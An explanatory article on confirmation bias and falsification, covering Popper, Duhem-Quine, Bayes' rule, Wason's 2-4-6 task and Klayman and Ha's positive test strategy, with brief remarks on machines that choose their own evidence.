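# Confirmation bias and falsification as models for how people and machines choose what to check

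## What do falsification, confirmation bias and active information gathering mean?

Confirmation bias is a tendency to search for, interpret or remember evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Falsification, also called refutation, means showing that a hypothesis is false by making an observation that it rules out. Both ideas matter most in active information gathering, which means choosing the next observation, question or experiment rather than learning from data that arrive unprompted. Scientists and people looking for lost keys do this, and computer programs now do it too.

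### A doctor chooses a test

A patient with heart failure arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The heart failure may have got worse, but the patient may also have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, which is rarer and dangerous. The doctor can order a blood test for BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain, or can look for a clot with a different blood test or a scan.

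Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 visits of this kind to US Veterans Affairs hospitals. Every patient had heart failure, but the triage nurse's note of the reason for the visit mentioned it in only 4.1% of cases. When the note did mention it, doctors ordered the BNP test more often (78.0% of visits against 71.1%, after adjustment for differences between patients), tested for a clot less often (8.8% against 13.4%) and found fewer clots during the visit (0.08% against 0.23%). Yet about the same share of both groups had a clot diagnosis within 30 days (1.2% and 1.1%). The note apparently didn't help identify who had a clot, and following it probably delayed diagnosis.

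This evidence is observational, and Ly and colleagues call the pattern anchoring (leaning too heavily on an early piece of information) rather than confirmation bias. They also cannot rule out that patients who talked to the nurse about their heart then told the doctor the same story. The case still illustrates most of the ideas needed for the rest of the subject. McKenzie's *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation* divides work with hypotheses into three stages: generating a hypothesis, testing it, and evaluating it in light of the result. The doctor's choice between a heart test and a clot test belongs to the testing stage.

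Two terms for that stage come from Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They imagine an astrophysicist with a hypothesis about which kinds of star have planets. Pointing the telescope at a star that should have planets if the hypothesis is right is a positive test, while pointing it at one that should have none is a negative test. Ordering a BNP test for suspected heart failure is also a positive test, because the doctor expects a raised level. The positive test strategy is the habit of making mostly positive tests, whatever the tester's motive.

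"Positive" here describes what the tester expects, not how the test comes out. A positive test can count against the hypothesis, since the star may turn out to have no planets. Making positive tests is therefore different from avoiding refutation, although people often confuse the two.

### Popper's asymmetry

The best-known case for seeking refutation starts from Popper's point, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. A single black swan, however, is enough to show that the conclusion is false. "All swans are white" covers every swan, including those nobody has seen, so no list of observed swans entails it. But it does entail that any particular swan is white. Anyone who finds a black swan can therefore reason that if the claim were true, this swan would be white, and since it is not white, the claim is false.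 Logicians call this inference *modus tollens*.

Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, proposed that a system of statements counts as empirical science only if experience could refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this criterion, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not, because no weather could contradict it. Popper called a theory that survives severe tests "corroborated", meaning that scientists have so far found no reason to discard it. He did not think that passing such tests made a theory true, or even probable.

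Popper's asymmetry concerns what an observation proves once somebody has made it. Choosing which observation to make next is a separate problem, because nobody knows beforehand where the black swan is. The asymmetry alone is therefore not enough to justify the advice, whose reasoning Klayman and Ha summarise, that scientists should make finding contrary cases their main aim because one contrary case can outweigh a lifetime of fitting ones.

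The asymmetry also depends on the claim being general. It reverses for a claim like "There is a black swan somewhere", which one sighting proves but no number of white swans can refute. "This patient's heart failure has got worse" is a claim about one person, and the doctor can test it only by using general claims about what failing hearts do to the blood.

### When a prediction fails, what is at fault?

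That reliance on other claims also causes trouble for refutation. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem, a French physicist writing before Popper, argued that a physicist never tests one hypothesis by itself. His example was an experiment on light. Isaac Newton had supposed that light consists of fast-moving particles. Combined with further assumptions about how matter attracts and repels those particles, this implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water.

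Duhem argued that Foucault had refuted the combination of the particle hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions, not the hypothesis alone. If H is the hypothesis and A is the auxiliary assumptions, meaning everything else that went into the prediction, then H and A together imply the prediction. When the prediction fails, it follows only that H is false, A is false, or both are. A physicist determined to keep the particles could have looked for different assumptions about how they behave in water. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the location of an illness from its effects on the whole body, and not to a watchmaker, who can take out the wheels and inspect them one at a time.

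Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended the point from physics to all knowledge. He wrote that statements about the world are tested against experience "only as a corporate body", and that a person can keep any of them by making drastic enough changes to their other beliefs, even claiming to have hallucinated if necessary. Philosophers now call this the Duhem-Quine thesis or problem.

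Blaming an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction is sometimes right, but the failure alone doesn't show whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers again proposed an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan and placed close to the sun. Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

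Popper admitted that anyone can save a theory in this way, so he proposed a rule that scientists should not rescue a theory with assumptions invented only for that purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also accepted that in practice one conflicting observation is never enough to falsify a theory, because observers make mistakes and instruments go wrong.

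A more practical remedy is to test auxiliary assumptions one by one. Spescha (2026), in *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences*, describes how scientists do this to narrow down what is at fault. Spescha thinks this is easier with laboratory apparatus than with data sets in the social sciences. A doctor who gets a surprisingly normal BNP result can similarly repeat the test on a fresh sample. Refutation therefore remains possible, but it usually takes more than one observation, and someone also has to choose the additional ones.

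### Three senses of confirmation bias

Psychologists use "confirmation bias" for several kinds of bias. Suppose the doctor already believes that the patient's heart is causing the symptoms. The doctor might order only heart tests, which is bias in search. The doctor might also dismiss a normal result as a laboratory error but accept an abnormal one without question, which is bias in interpretation. A week later, the doctor might remember the swollen ankles but forget the normal result, which is bias in memory.

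Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, adds that the term usually refers to something people do unwittingly, so a defence lawyer who deliberately presents only one side would not usually count. Nickerson also separates motivated bias, where people protect a belief they care about, from unmotivated bias, where they favour a hypothesis in which they have no stake. Unmotivated bias is harder to explain, and it is more relevant to machines because it does not depend on wanting anything.

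Teovanović and Berthet, in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, tested whether the three senses describe one underlying tendency. They gave 200 people in France nine tasks, three for each sense, and compared how often participants chose confirming and disconfirming items. The preference for confirming items was largest in search, at 1.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 in memory and 0.31 in the weighing of evidence. Scores on the tasks correlated only modestly, and a statistical model with three related but separate tendencies fitted the data better than one with a single general tendency.

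The ranking deserves some caution because, as the researchers point out, they adapted all nine tasks from experiments on search. Still, the three senses are separate, which is a good reason not to draw conclusions about one from another. Search is the sense that bears on choosing what to check, so from here on "confirmation bias" means bias in search unless otherwise stated.

McKenzie uses the term "confirmation bias" more narrowly, applying it to one-sided testing only if the testing regularly leaves people overconfident. A doctor who orders only heart tests, but remembers that nobody has yet looked for a clot and stays suitably unsure, has searched inefficiently but isn't biased in this sense. Judging whether someone is suitably unsure requires a standard for how confident they should be.

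People who are eager to refute a theory can still be biased. Duhem quotes the physiologist Claude Bernard, who complained of scientists who experiment only to destroy other people's theories and record only the results that suit that purpose. Nickerson would count this as confirmation bias too, because these scientists favour their own belief that the theory is false.

### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

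The usual standard comes from probability theory. A prior is the probability that somebody gives to a hypothesis before an observation, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis H, a single rival R and an observation D:

P(H given D) = P(H) × P(D given H) ÷ [P(H) × P(D given H) + P(R) × P(D given R)]

McKenzie gives an example with two kinds of imaginary creature, Gloms and Fizos, which live on the same planet in equal numbers. Ten per cent of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wear hula hoops. You meet a creature and want to know whether it is a Glom, so your prior is 0.5. If it wears a hula hoop, the posterior is 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.17. If it does not, the posterior is 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.64.

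Someone who updates by Bayes' rule cannot choose a question that will raise their confidence on average. Overall, 30% of the creatures wear hula hoops and 70% do not, and the average of the two posteriors, weighted by those chances, is 0.5, the same as the starting probability. This holds for every question. They can choose a question that will probably raise their confidence a little, but only at the risk of a larger fall.

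How much an observation changes the probability of a hypothesis depends on how well it fits that hypothesis compared with its rivals. Nickerson explains this with the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. Breathlessness fits heart failure very well, but it also fits a clot, so it does little to distinguish them. The resulting probability also depends on the prior, which is the probability before the observation. In the study by Ly and colleagues, 1.1% of patients turned out to have a clot. With a prior of 1.1%, a result five times as likely with a clot as without one would raise the probability only to about 5%.

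Popper's asymmetry is an extreme case of updating probabilities on evidence. If a hypothesis rules out an observation that then occurs, its posterior probability is zero. An observation that fits the hypothesis can raise its posterior, but not to one while a rival with nonzero probability also allows that observation. Popper rejected this approach. He argued that assigning probabilities to theories needs a principle of induction to justify it, that this principle needs another, and so on without end. Most later work on choosing tests uses probabilities anyway, because they allow a test to be scored before it is carried out. One such score is expected information gain, the average amount by which the test should reduce uncertainty.

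### Passive and active learning

An active learner chooses its examples, while a passive learner takes whatever examples it is given. In machine learning, "active learning" specifically means that the program chooses which examples to have labelled. A label is the right answer for an example, and getting one usually takes somebody's time or money.

Suppose a program has to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,000 doses, and every higher dose works too. If results arrive in random order, the program can identify that dose with certainty only after seeing the results for it and for the dose just below it, which on average takes about two-thirds of all the doses. If the program can choose which doses to test, it needs at most ten tests, because it can test the middle dose, discard the half of the range that the result rules out, and repeat.

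Psychologists have long studied how people actively gather information. McKenzie describes experiments from 1956 in which Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin laid out cards showing shapes of various sizes and colours. Participants had to work out which cards belonged to a hidden category by picking cards and asking whether they belonged. Someone who had learned that a large red triangle belonged might guess "large shapes", and that guess then influenced which card they picked next. In Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task of 1960, people likewise look for a rule about number triples by proposing triples of their own.

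Because an active learner chooses what to check, a wrong idea can keep it asking in the wrong place and missing cases it would never think to ask about, which a passive learner may come across by chance. The emergency doctors, for example, could not find clots in patients they did not test.

### Three claims about machines

Many programs now gather their own evidence. Some choose which examples to have labelled. Others are research agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to plan and carry out investigations. People who apply Popper's ideas and the psychology of confirmation bias to such programs usually make one or more of three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

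People search for evidence in a lopsided way, which is a warning that machines choosing their own evidence may well do the same. Experiments on people give us reason to suspect this, but we have to run experiments on machines to settle the question.

Another is the recommendation that a machine choosing its own evidence should try to refute its current hypothesis rather than look for cases that fit it. Whether this is good advice depends on how well it works compared with the alternatives, and that would be an open question even if no human had ever shown confirmation bias.

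The remaining claim, by contrast, is that human habits may be worth copying. Klayman and Ha argue that, under realistic conditions, the positive test strategy is often a good way to find out whether a hypothesis is true, though it leads to systematic errors in some tasks. If they are right about people, a designer might want to build this strategy into a program, at least for tasks similar to those where it works.

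## Do people try to confirm their own hypotheses?

The claim that people search for evidence in a lopsided way rests largely on one small experiment and its many later variations. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology undergraduates in London what is now called the 2-4-6 task.

### How the 2-4-6 task works

Wason told each student that 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule about how the three numbers were related. The student had to discover this target rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, or triples, and giving a reason for each choice. After each triple, Wason said whether it conformed. The student kept a written record, so the task did not depend on memory. Wason told students to use as few triples as possible and to announce a rule only when they felt "highly confident" of it. If the announced rule was wrong, he said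 so, and the student could continue for up to 45 minutes in total.

One 19-year-old student started with 1, 3, 5, because each number was two more than the last. That sequence conformed to the rule, as did 16, 18, 20 and then 99, 101, 103, which she chose "to test the progression of two theory, using odd numbers". She announced that the rule was adding two, and said the numbers could hardly have any other connection.

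She was wrong, because the target rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Every triple that goes up in twos is also in increasing order, so Wason would have said yes to any she proposed. To find her mistake, she needed to try a triple like 2, 4, 7, which breaks her rule but fits the target rule.

Another student, aged 25, also started with even numbers going up in twos. But she then tried even numbers going up in fours (2, 6, 10), going down (6, 4, 2) and going up in irregular steps (8, 54, 98), and then odd numbers (1, 17, 23). After nine triples and nine minutes, she correctly gave the rule as "ascending numbers".

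### What Wason found

Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule at their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. After being told they were wrong, ten students found the rule at their second attempt, and 21 of the 29 had found it by the end. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people become confident too early than that they cannot work out the rule. Wason would reply that his students had an experimenter to correct them, whereas in real life "there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences".

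Wason also measured how the students searched. He compared each triple with the student's reason for choosing it and with the reasons for that student's earlier triples. If a student had written "even numbers increasing in twos", a later triple of 2, 6, 10 was incompatible with that reason, while 20, 22, 24 was compatible. Wason then divided the number of incompatible cases by the number of compatible ones. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first answer was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first answer was wrong. Fifteen of those 22 produced no incompatible triples before announcing their rule.

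The difference is big, but its cause is hard to know. The successful students proposed an average of 8.0 triples before their first announcement, compared with 3.7 for the others. Students who propose more triples also give more reasons that a later triple can conflict with, so the ratio partly measures persistence. The instruction to use few triples may also have encouraged some students to stop early. Klayman and Ha note that people seem willing to test more widely when they have enough chances to test and no pressure to decide quickly.

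After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next triple they proposed still fitted that rule in more than half of cases. Three students later announced the same rule again in different words. The 19-year-old first announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two. When Wason rejected this, she tried three more triples and announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on how somebody pronounced it.

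Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem does not look scientific. He thought they lacked the attitude Popper recommended, a willingness to try to refute one's own ideas.

### Wetherick's objection

In 1962 the psychologist N. E. Wetherick objected that Wason could not tell what his students were trying to do. Wason had treated a triple that fitted the student's hypothesis as an attempt to confirm it. But a positive test like this can also refute the hypothesis, and a student may propose one while prepared for the answer to be no.

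Wason's own records contain cases that look like this. A 23-year-old student who suspected a "step interval of two" proposed 7, 9, 11 to see whether the rule also worked for numbers not divisible by two. If the target rule had been "even numbers going up in twos", the answer would have been no, and he would have learned that his hypothesis was too broad. The 19-year-old's 99, 101, 103 was also a positive test, and it could have refuted her hypothesis in the same way.

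Wason replied in the same year. According to Klayman and Ha, he had designed the task to mislead people who made only positive tests, in order to show the dangers of doing so. That is a good defence of the claim that the students used a poor strategy for this task, but it does not really answer Wetherick's objection, which was about what the students intended. Klayman and Ha think the two men were partly arguing about different things, because "seeking disconfirmation" can mean either proposing a case that you expect to get a "no" or proposing the case most likely to prove you wrong.

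### Discovering the laws of an artificial universe

Experiments with number triples differ greatly from real research, where people usually have more than one thing to discover and nobody can tell them whether they have finished. Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney therefore built computer simulations in which participants fired particles at shapes on a screen and tried to work out the laws governing the particles' motion.

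In a 1977 experiment, participants formed a hypothesis and then chose between pairs of new scenes. One scene in a pair would probably produce more observations that fitted the hypothesis, while the other let them test alternatives. Participants strongly preferred the first kind, and telling them to look for disconfirmation did not change this. But when they found evidence that plainly contradicted their hypothesis, they generally rejected the hypothesis. They were therefore more biased in choosing evidence than in interpreting it, at least in a fairly simple setting where the contradiction was obvious.

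*When Falsification Fails*, by Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, describes the 1978 version, which was much harder. Its universe was spread over nine screens and contained 27 objects of different shapes, sizes and brightness. Participants could fire particles from any position and in any direction, and invisible boundaries around two-thirds of the objects deflected the particles. Half of the participants were first taught extensively about the value of falsification and about "strong inference", a method of setting up rival hypotheses and designing experiments to eliminate them, but they still mostly tried to confirm their hypotheses.

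The few participants who readily abandoned a hypothesis when evidence contradicted it ended up further from the laws of the universe than when they started. Mynatt and colleagues suggested that people may need some theory, even a wrong one, before they can find regularities. Someone who drops every idea at the first bad result never keeps one long enough to learn where it works. But there were few such participants, and since they chose their own approach, they may have given up hypotheses because they were already lost.

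Garavan and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people to strategies at random. Twenty undergraduates, most of them studying biology or physical science, explored a larger universe with 55 objects. Those told to generate several hypotheses and try to falsify them did significantly worse than those given no such instructions. The sample was small, but random assignment makes this better evidence that the instructions themselves hurt performance.

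Tweney later proposed, as a compromise, that people should look for confirmation early on, when they know little, and for disconfirmation once they have a well-developed hypothesis. Garavan and colleagues also tried to test this by giving some participants information that should have put them in a more advanced position. The information made no difference, apparently because few of them paid attention to it, so the experiment provides little evidence for or against Tweney's proposal.

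Somewhat better support comes from a 1993 experiment by Kevin Dunbar, which Garavan and colleagues also describe. Dunbar led 20 participants to think of genes as switching other genes on, then asked them to explain a simulated system in which genes inhibited others. At the end, 13 still believed that a gene was switching something on, and three more kept parts of that idea. All of them had started by trying to confirm it, and those tests produced surprising results. Participants who found the answer made explaining these results their new goal, while the others stretched the old hypothesis to fit them. In a second experiment, Dunbar added a gene that did switch another on. More people then discovered the inhibition, perhaps because they had found what they were looking for and could turn to the remaining results.

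People responded to refutation differently across tasks. Participants in the simple 1977 world usually dropped the refuted hypothesis, while some of Wason's students reworded it and most of Dunbar's participants patched it. In the 1978 universe, participants who dropped refuted hypotheses too quickly tended to do badly. A refutation is only useful to someone who can think of a better hypothesis.

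### Are scientists any different?

The available studies don't suggest that scientists do better than other people, even though testing hypotheses is their job. Garavan and colleagues report that in 1977 Michael Mahoney and Bobby DeMonbreun compared how 30 scientists with doctorates and 15 Protestant ministers solved problems, and found no difference in how well they reasoned. Other researchers found the usual pattern on the 2-4-6 task among engineers and statisticians.

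Some scientists also seem unsure of the logic. *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) reports a national survey in which most scientists preferred experiments that would confirm a hypothesis, and over half did not recognise *modus tollens*, the inference behind Popper's black swan, as valid. In a 1983 study of 72 scientists, nearly half made the same mistake. Ian Mitroff interviewed 40 NASA scientists in the early 1970s and found that they were deeply committed to their own theories and thought this was good.

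All of this evidence is indirect, because puzzles, questionnaires and interviews do not show which experiments scientists choose to run in their own laboratories. A scientist who fails a logic question may still be good at designing controls, and one who is devoted to a theory usually has rivals who would like to refute it.

### Does telling people to refute their hypotheses help?

In 1980, Tweney and colleagues told participants in the 2-4-6 task to look for refutation, which should have solved the problem if people simply don't realise that they should do so. The participants did propose more triples intended to disconfirm their hypotheses, but they were no more likely to discover the rule. Teaching people to consider several hypotheses at once did not help either.

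Later results are mixed, and accounts of them differ. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) reports that participants who received similar instructions from Michael and Margaret Gorman in 1984 did better than those who received no advice. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reviews the same line of research and describes the results as controversial, reporting that the instructions helped in a card game and in a two-rule version of the 2-4-6 task, but not in the original version.

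One likely reason for the weak results is that the advice to seek refutation doesn't tell people where to look, which is the difficult part. A person who believes that the rule is "going up in twos" can follow the advice by proposing 9, 5, 1. The answer is no, as they expected, and they learn nothing, because both their rule and the target rule exclude that triple. As Wason pointed out, only a triple that breaks the person's rule and still gets a yes can show that their rule is too narrow.

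### Why two rules are easier than one

The most successful early change to the task was to tell participants that there were two rules to discover. Tweney and colleagues did this in another of their 1980 experiments. Every triple was either "DAX" or "MED", and the experimenter answered with one of these words instead of yes or no. DAX meant numbers in increasing order, the same rule as before, and MED meant everything else.

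This is logically the same task, since MED is another name for "does not conform". Yet 60% of participants got the DAX rule right at their first announcement, compared with about 20% in typical studies of the original version. Michael Gorman and colleagues found a larger difference in 1987 with a harder target rule, when 88% of participants solved the two-rule version and 21% solved the ordinary one.

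Klayman and Ha point out that participants achieved this while making fewer negative tests than usual. This seems paradoxical, because the original task can't be solved reliably without negative tests.

This is because participants now had two hypotheses and made positive tests of both. Suppose someone thinks that DAX means "going up in twos" and MED means "going up in other steps". To make a positive test of the MED rule, they propose 1, 2, 3 and expect to hear "MED". The experimenter answers "DAX", which refutes both hypotheses. In the ordinary version, the same person would have had to propose 1, 2, 3 while expecting a "no", which people rarely do. Naming the leftover triples makes them worth investigating. Tweney and colleagues similarly thought that negative information had become relevant, "instead of something to be ignored".

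Having two names is not always enough for people to find the rule. In experiments from 2006 to 2012, Maggie Gale and Linden Ball gave participants an example of a MED triple alongside 2, 4, 6. According to Branchini and colleagues, about 75% succeeded when the example was 6, 4, 2, but only about 34% did when it was 9, 8, 1 and about 20% when it was 4, 4, 4. The triple 6, 4, 2 differs from 2, 4, 6 only in direction, which is what the target rule is about. The triple 9, 8, 1 also has uneven steps, and 4, 4, 4 draws attention to whether the numbers are equal. Because 6, 4, 2 nearly gives away the answer, some of its advantage probably comes from the hint and not from better testing.

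People can also do better without changing how they test. In 2001 Sandrine Rossi and colleagues presented 2, 4, 6 as a triple that *broke* the rule, which was now "decreasing numbers". Participants still based their guesses on the features of 2, 4, 6, and often proposed triples such as 3, 5, 7, but were now told no. They received more than four times as many negative answers as a comparison group doing the usual task, and proposed almost twice as many triples before announcing a rule. In over half of cases, the first rule they announced was correct. The same way of testing that misled Wason's students now produced many refutations, because triples that fit the obvious guesses broke the rule.

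### Thinking in opposites

Branchini and colleagues tried a different approach in a 2023 experiment with the original one-rule task. Before starting, 60 of the 120 participants learned a procedure. The experimenter explained it with shapes to avoid giving hints about numbers. If all the shapes in an example had straight sides, participants were to try some with curved sides. If these also fit the rule, it didn't matter whether the sides were straight, and participants were to move on to another property. They then had to do the same with numbers, writing down a property of the triple and proposing a new triple with the opposite property.

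Within three announcements, 47 of the 60 trained participants found the rule, compared with 22 of the 60 who received no training. The difference was greatest at the first announcement, when 27 trained participants and only three untrained participants were right. At some point, 95% of the trained group proposed a descending triple, compared with 60% of the untrained group. However, the trained participants took longer to reach the right answer.

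The untrained group also serves as a repetition of Wason's experiment, more than 60 years later. Only 5% of them were right first time, compared with 21% of Wason's students.

In 2025, Branchini and colleagues tested whether the training in opposites worked only because it made people look closely at the properties of 2, 4, 6. They added a group of 60 who listed properties and proposed triples that shared them, without thinking about opposites. Only 38% of this group succeeded, about the same as with no training (37%) and far below the group that used opposites (78%). The opposites group also proposed fewer triples before each announcement than the untrained group, so persistence does not explain its higher success rate. The success rates for the opposites and untrained groups match those from 2023 to the second decimal place. The two papers may therefore share participants, and it would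 be unwise to count the second as an independent replication.

Thinking in opposites probably works better than a general instruction to disconfirm because it tells people how to construct the next triple. Wason described almost the same method in 1960, in which a student takes a triple that conforms to the rule, changes it so that it no longer fits the hypothesis, and checks whether it still conforms. He thought this was "not difficult to apply", and the training results suggest he was right, provided someone explains the method first.

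The method suits the 2-4-6 task especially well, because a triple has only a few obvious properties and most of them don't matter. It would be much harder to use in an artificial universe with 55 objects and invisible boundaries. Branchini and colleagues warn against generalizing from this one task to all hypothesis testing.

### What are people trying to do?

These experiments leave little doubt that people mostly make positive tests when they have a single hypothesis, but the reason is less clear. Wason's students had no reason to care whether the rule was "going up in twos", so they were probably not protecting a belief, although they may have enjoyed hearing yes. Wason considered whether the students who announced several wrong rules did not know how to refute their hypotheses or preferred to ask him for the answer. He thought a mere preference was unlikely because the method of refutation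 was so easy.

A 1993 experiment by Yaakov Kareev and Nehemia Halberstadt, described by Garavan and colleagues, suggests that people value refutation when they can see it. Participants judged how useful various triples would be to an imaginary person doing the 2-4-6 task. Those who did not know the target rule gave the highest ratings to positive tests. A second group knew the rule, so they could see how each test would turn out, and they rated refutations as more useful than confirmations. They gave the highest ratings to negative tests that refuted the hypothesis and also uncovered a new triple that fit the rule. The preference for positive tests therefore looks more like a failure to foresee which tests will be useful than a dislike of being proved wrong.

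How people test hypotheses also depends on the task. Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, found that students looked for disconfirmation when they only had to evaluate a hypothesis. When they also had to come up with hypotheses, they used what Farris and Revlin call a counterfactual strategy. They supposed that the current hypothesis was false, thought of an alternative and tested that. For example, someone who suspects that the rule is "even numbers going up in twos" might wonder about odd numbers and propose 1, 3, 5. An observer who thinks the person has already switched to the odd-number hypothesis will record a positive test, although the person chose the triple to find out whether the first hypothesis was wrong.

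To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know which answer a participant expected and what the participant would have concluded from the opposite answer. Wason asked his students only for their reasons. One student repeatedly wrote "To test this theory", which could equally well come from someone hoping for a yes or someone prepared for a no.

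## Is testing cases that fit the hypothesis a mistake?

Most of Wason's students proposed triples that fitted the rule they had in mind, and most went on to announce a wrong rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about human reasoning and the dangers of AI, concludes that proposing such triples was the mistake. He does so in *Positive Bias*, an essay built around the 2-4-6 task.

Yudkowsky distinguishes the habit of testing cases that fit a hypothesis from confirmation bias, because people can do this without trying to protect a belief. He calls it positive bias and treats it as a flaw of instinct that people can hear about for days and still not notice in themselves. His remedy is to practise until looking for cases that should not fit becomes a reflex.

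Yudkowsky is right about what went wrong in the 2-4-6 task, but that doesn't mean the reflex would help elsewhere. An early commenter on the essay gave a counterexample. Suppose the third number must be the sum of the first two, and you guess that it is the first minus the second. If you test 4, 6, −2, which fits your guess, the answer is no, and you know at once that you are wrong. If you test 4, 6, 8, which doesn't fit your guess, the answer is also no, but you expected that, so you don't find out that your guess is wrong.

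### Expecting a no is not the same as looking for a refutation

Klayman and Ha worked out the general version of this objection in 1987, using the distinction they drew in Wason's dispute with Wetherick. Testing a case where you expect a no is the best way to refute a hypothesis only if the hypothesis and the target rule are related in a certain way.

There are five possible relations. The table shows them for someone who believes that the rule is "going up in twos".

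| Hypothesis compared with target rule | Example of a target rule | Can a positive test refute the hypothesis? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 gets a yes |
| Too broad | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a no | No |
| Overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a no | Yes: 4, 6, 2 gets a yes |
| Disjoint (no case in common) | Decreasing numbers | Yes, every time | Yes: 6, 4, 2 gets a yes |
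| Identical | Going up in twos | No | No |

The pattern arises because a hypothesis can be wrong in two ways. Only a positive test can reveal a false positive, which is a case that the hypothesis includes but the target rule excludes. Finding a false negative, a case that the rule includes but the hypothesis leaves out, requires a negative test. A hypothesis that is too narrow produces only false negatives, and one that is too broad produces only false positives.

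Outside the laboratory, people rarely know whether their hypothesis is too narrow or too broad. Klayman and Ha imagine a manufacturer that believes television commercials are the way to sell its products. If any visual advertising would work, the belief is too narrow, and every new commercial will succeed without revealing the error. If only prime-time commercials work, the belief is too broad. The manufacturer could then try radio and magazines for years, see them fail as expected, and never learn that daytime commercials fail too. Only a positive test, such as running a daytime commercial, could refute the belief in this second case.

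### How likely is each test to refute the hypothesis?

A tester who doesn't know the relation can still work out which test is the better bet. Let p(t) be the share of all cases that the target rule covers, p(h) the share that the hypothesis covers, and p(t and h) the share that both cover. A positive test takes a case at random from those that the hypothesis covers, and refutes the hypothesis if that case is not a target:

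Chance that a positive test refutes = 1 − p(t and h) ÷ p(h)

A negative test takes a case from everything else, which is a share of 1 − p(h). It refutes the hypothesis if the case turns out to be a target. The targets that the hypothesis misses make up p(t) − p(t and h) of all cases, so:

Chance that a negative test refutes = [p(t) − p(t and h)] ÷ [1 − p(h)]

Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease. A doctor hypothesizes that a particular 100 people have it, and is right about 60 of them. If the doctor examines one of those 100 people, the chance of finding someone healthy is 40%. If the doctor examines one of the other 900, the chance of finding someone with the disease is 40 in 900, or about 4.4%.

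The hypothesis produces 40 false positives and 40 false negatives. The false positives are among the 100 people who fit the hypothesis, and the false negatives are among the 900 who don't, so a positive test is nine times as likely as a negative test to find an error.

When p(h) and p(t) are equal, the hypothesis makes as many false positives as false negatives. If both shares are p, a positive test is (1 − p) ÷ p times as likely to refute the hypothesis as a negative test. This ratio is 99 when p is 0.01, 9 when p is 0.1, and 1 when p is 0.5. It doesn't depend on the overlap, so the tester can choose between the tests without knowing how good the hypothesis is. The tester needs only a rough idea of how common the target is, which is usually easier to get than an explanation of it. For example, psychiatrists knew that schizophrenia affected less than 1% of people long before anyone could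 say what distinguished those people from the rest.

Klayman and Ha also consider looking for false negatives among cases already known to be targets. The doctor could check whether the hypothesis picks out each of the 100 people known to be ill. It misses 40 of them, so each check has a 0.40 chance of revealing a false negative, compared with 0.044 for a negative test. Meteorologists who want to know whether certain weather conditions are necessary for tornadoes can look at places where tornadoes occurred, which is much quicker than watching for tornadoes when those conditions are absent. Klayman and Ha count this method as part of the positive test strategy too. Wason's students could hardly use this method, because they began with only one known target.

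So far, one refutation has been enough to settle the matter. Klayman and Ha's argument also covers hypotheses that are only probably right or wrong, where a confirmation can change your confidence more than a refutation does. Suppose you think a hypothesis has a 20% chance of being right and a positive test has a 70% chance of refuting it. A refutation would lower your confidence from 0.2 to 0, while a confirmation would raise it, by Bayes' rule, to 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67. But a confirmation is less likely, and multiplying each change by its probability gives 0.14 for both. Someone who considers only possible refutations therefore ignores half of the expected change in confidence.

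When test results can be wrong, or when no rule fits perfectly, even the best hypothesis will sometimes fail. Klayman and Ha then advise choosing the test whose expected failure rate is furthest above that unavoidable minimum. Positive tests still tend to be the better choice if the target is rare and the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the target does.

### Why the 2-4-6 task reverses the advice

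The same formulas explain why positive tests worked so badly for Wason's students. If each number in a triple can be anything from 1 to 100, there are a million possible triples. "Going up in twos" covers only 96 of them. "Increasing numbers" covers 161,700, or about a sixth, because three different numbers can come in six orders and only one is increasing.

All 96 triples that fit the hypothesis (numbers that go up in twos) also fit the true rule (increasing numbers), so a positive test can't refute the hypothesis. A random negative test refutes it with a probability of about 0.16.

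The target is still fairly rare, as Klayman and Ha's argument requires, but it covers nearly 1,700 times as many triples as the hypothesis. By starting with 2, 4, 6, Wason led people to hypotheses that were far too narrow.

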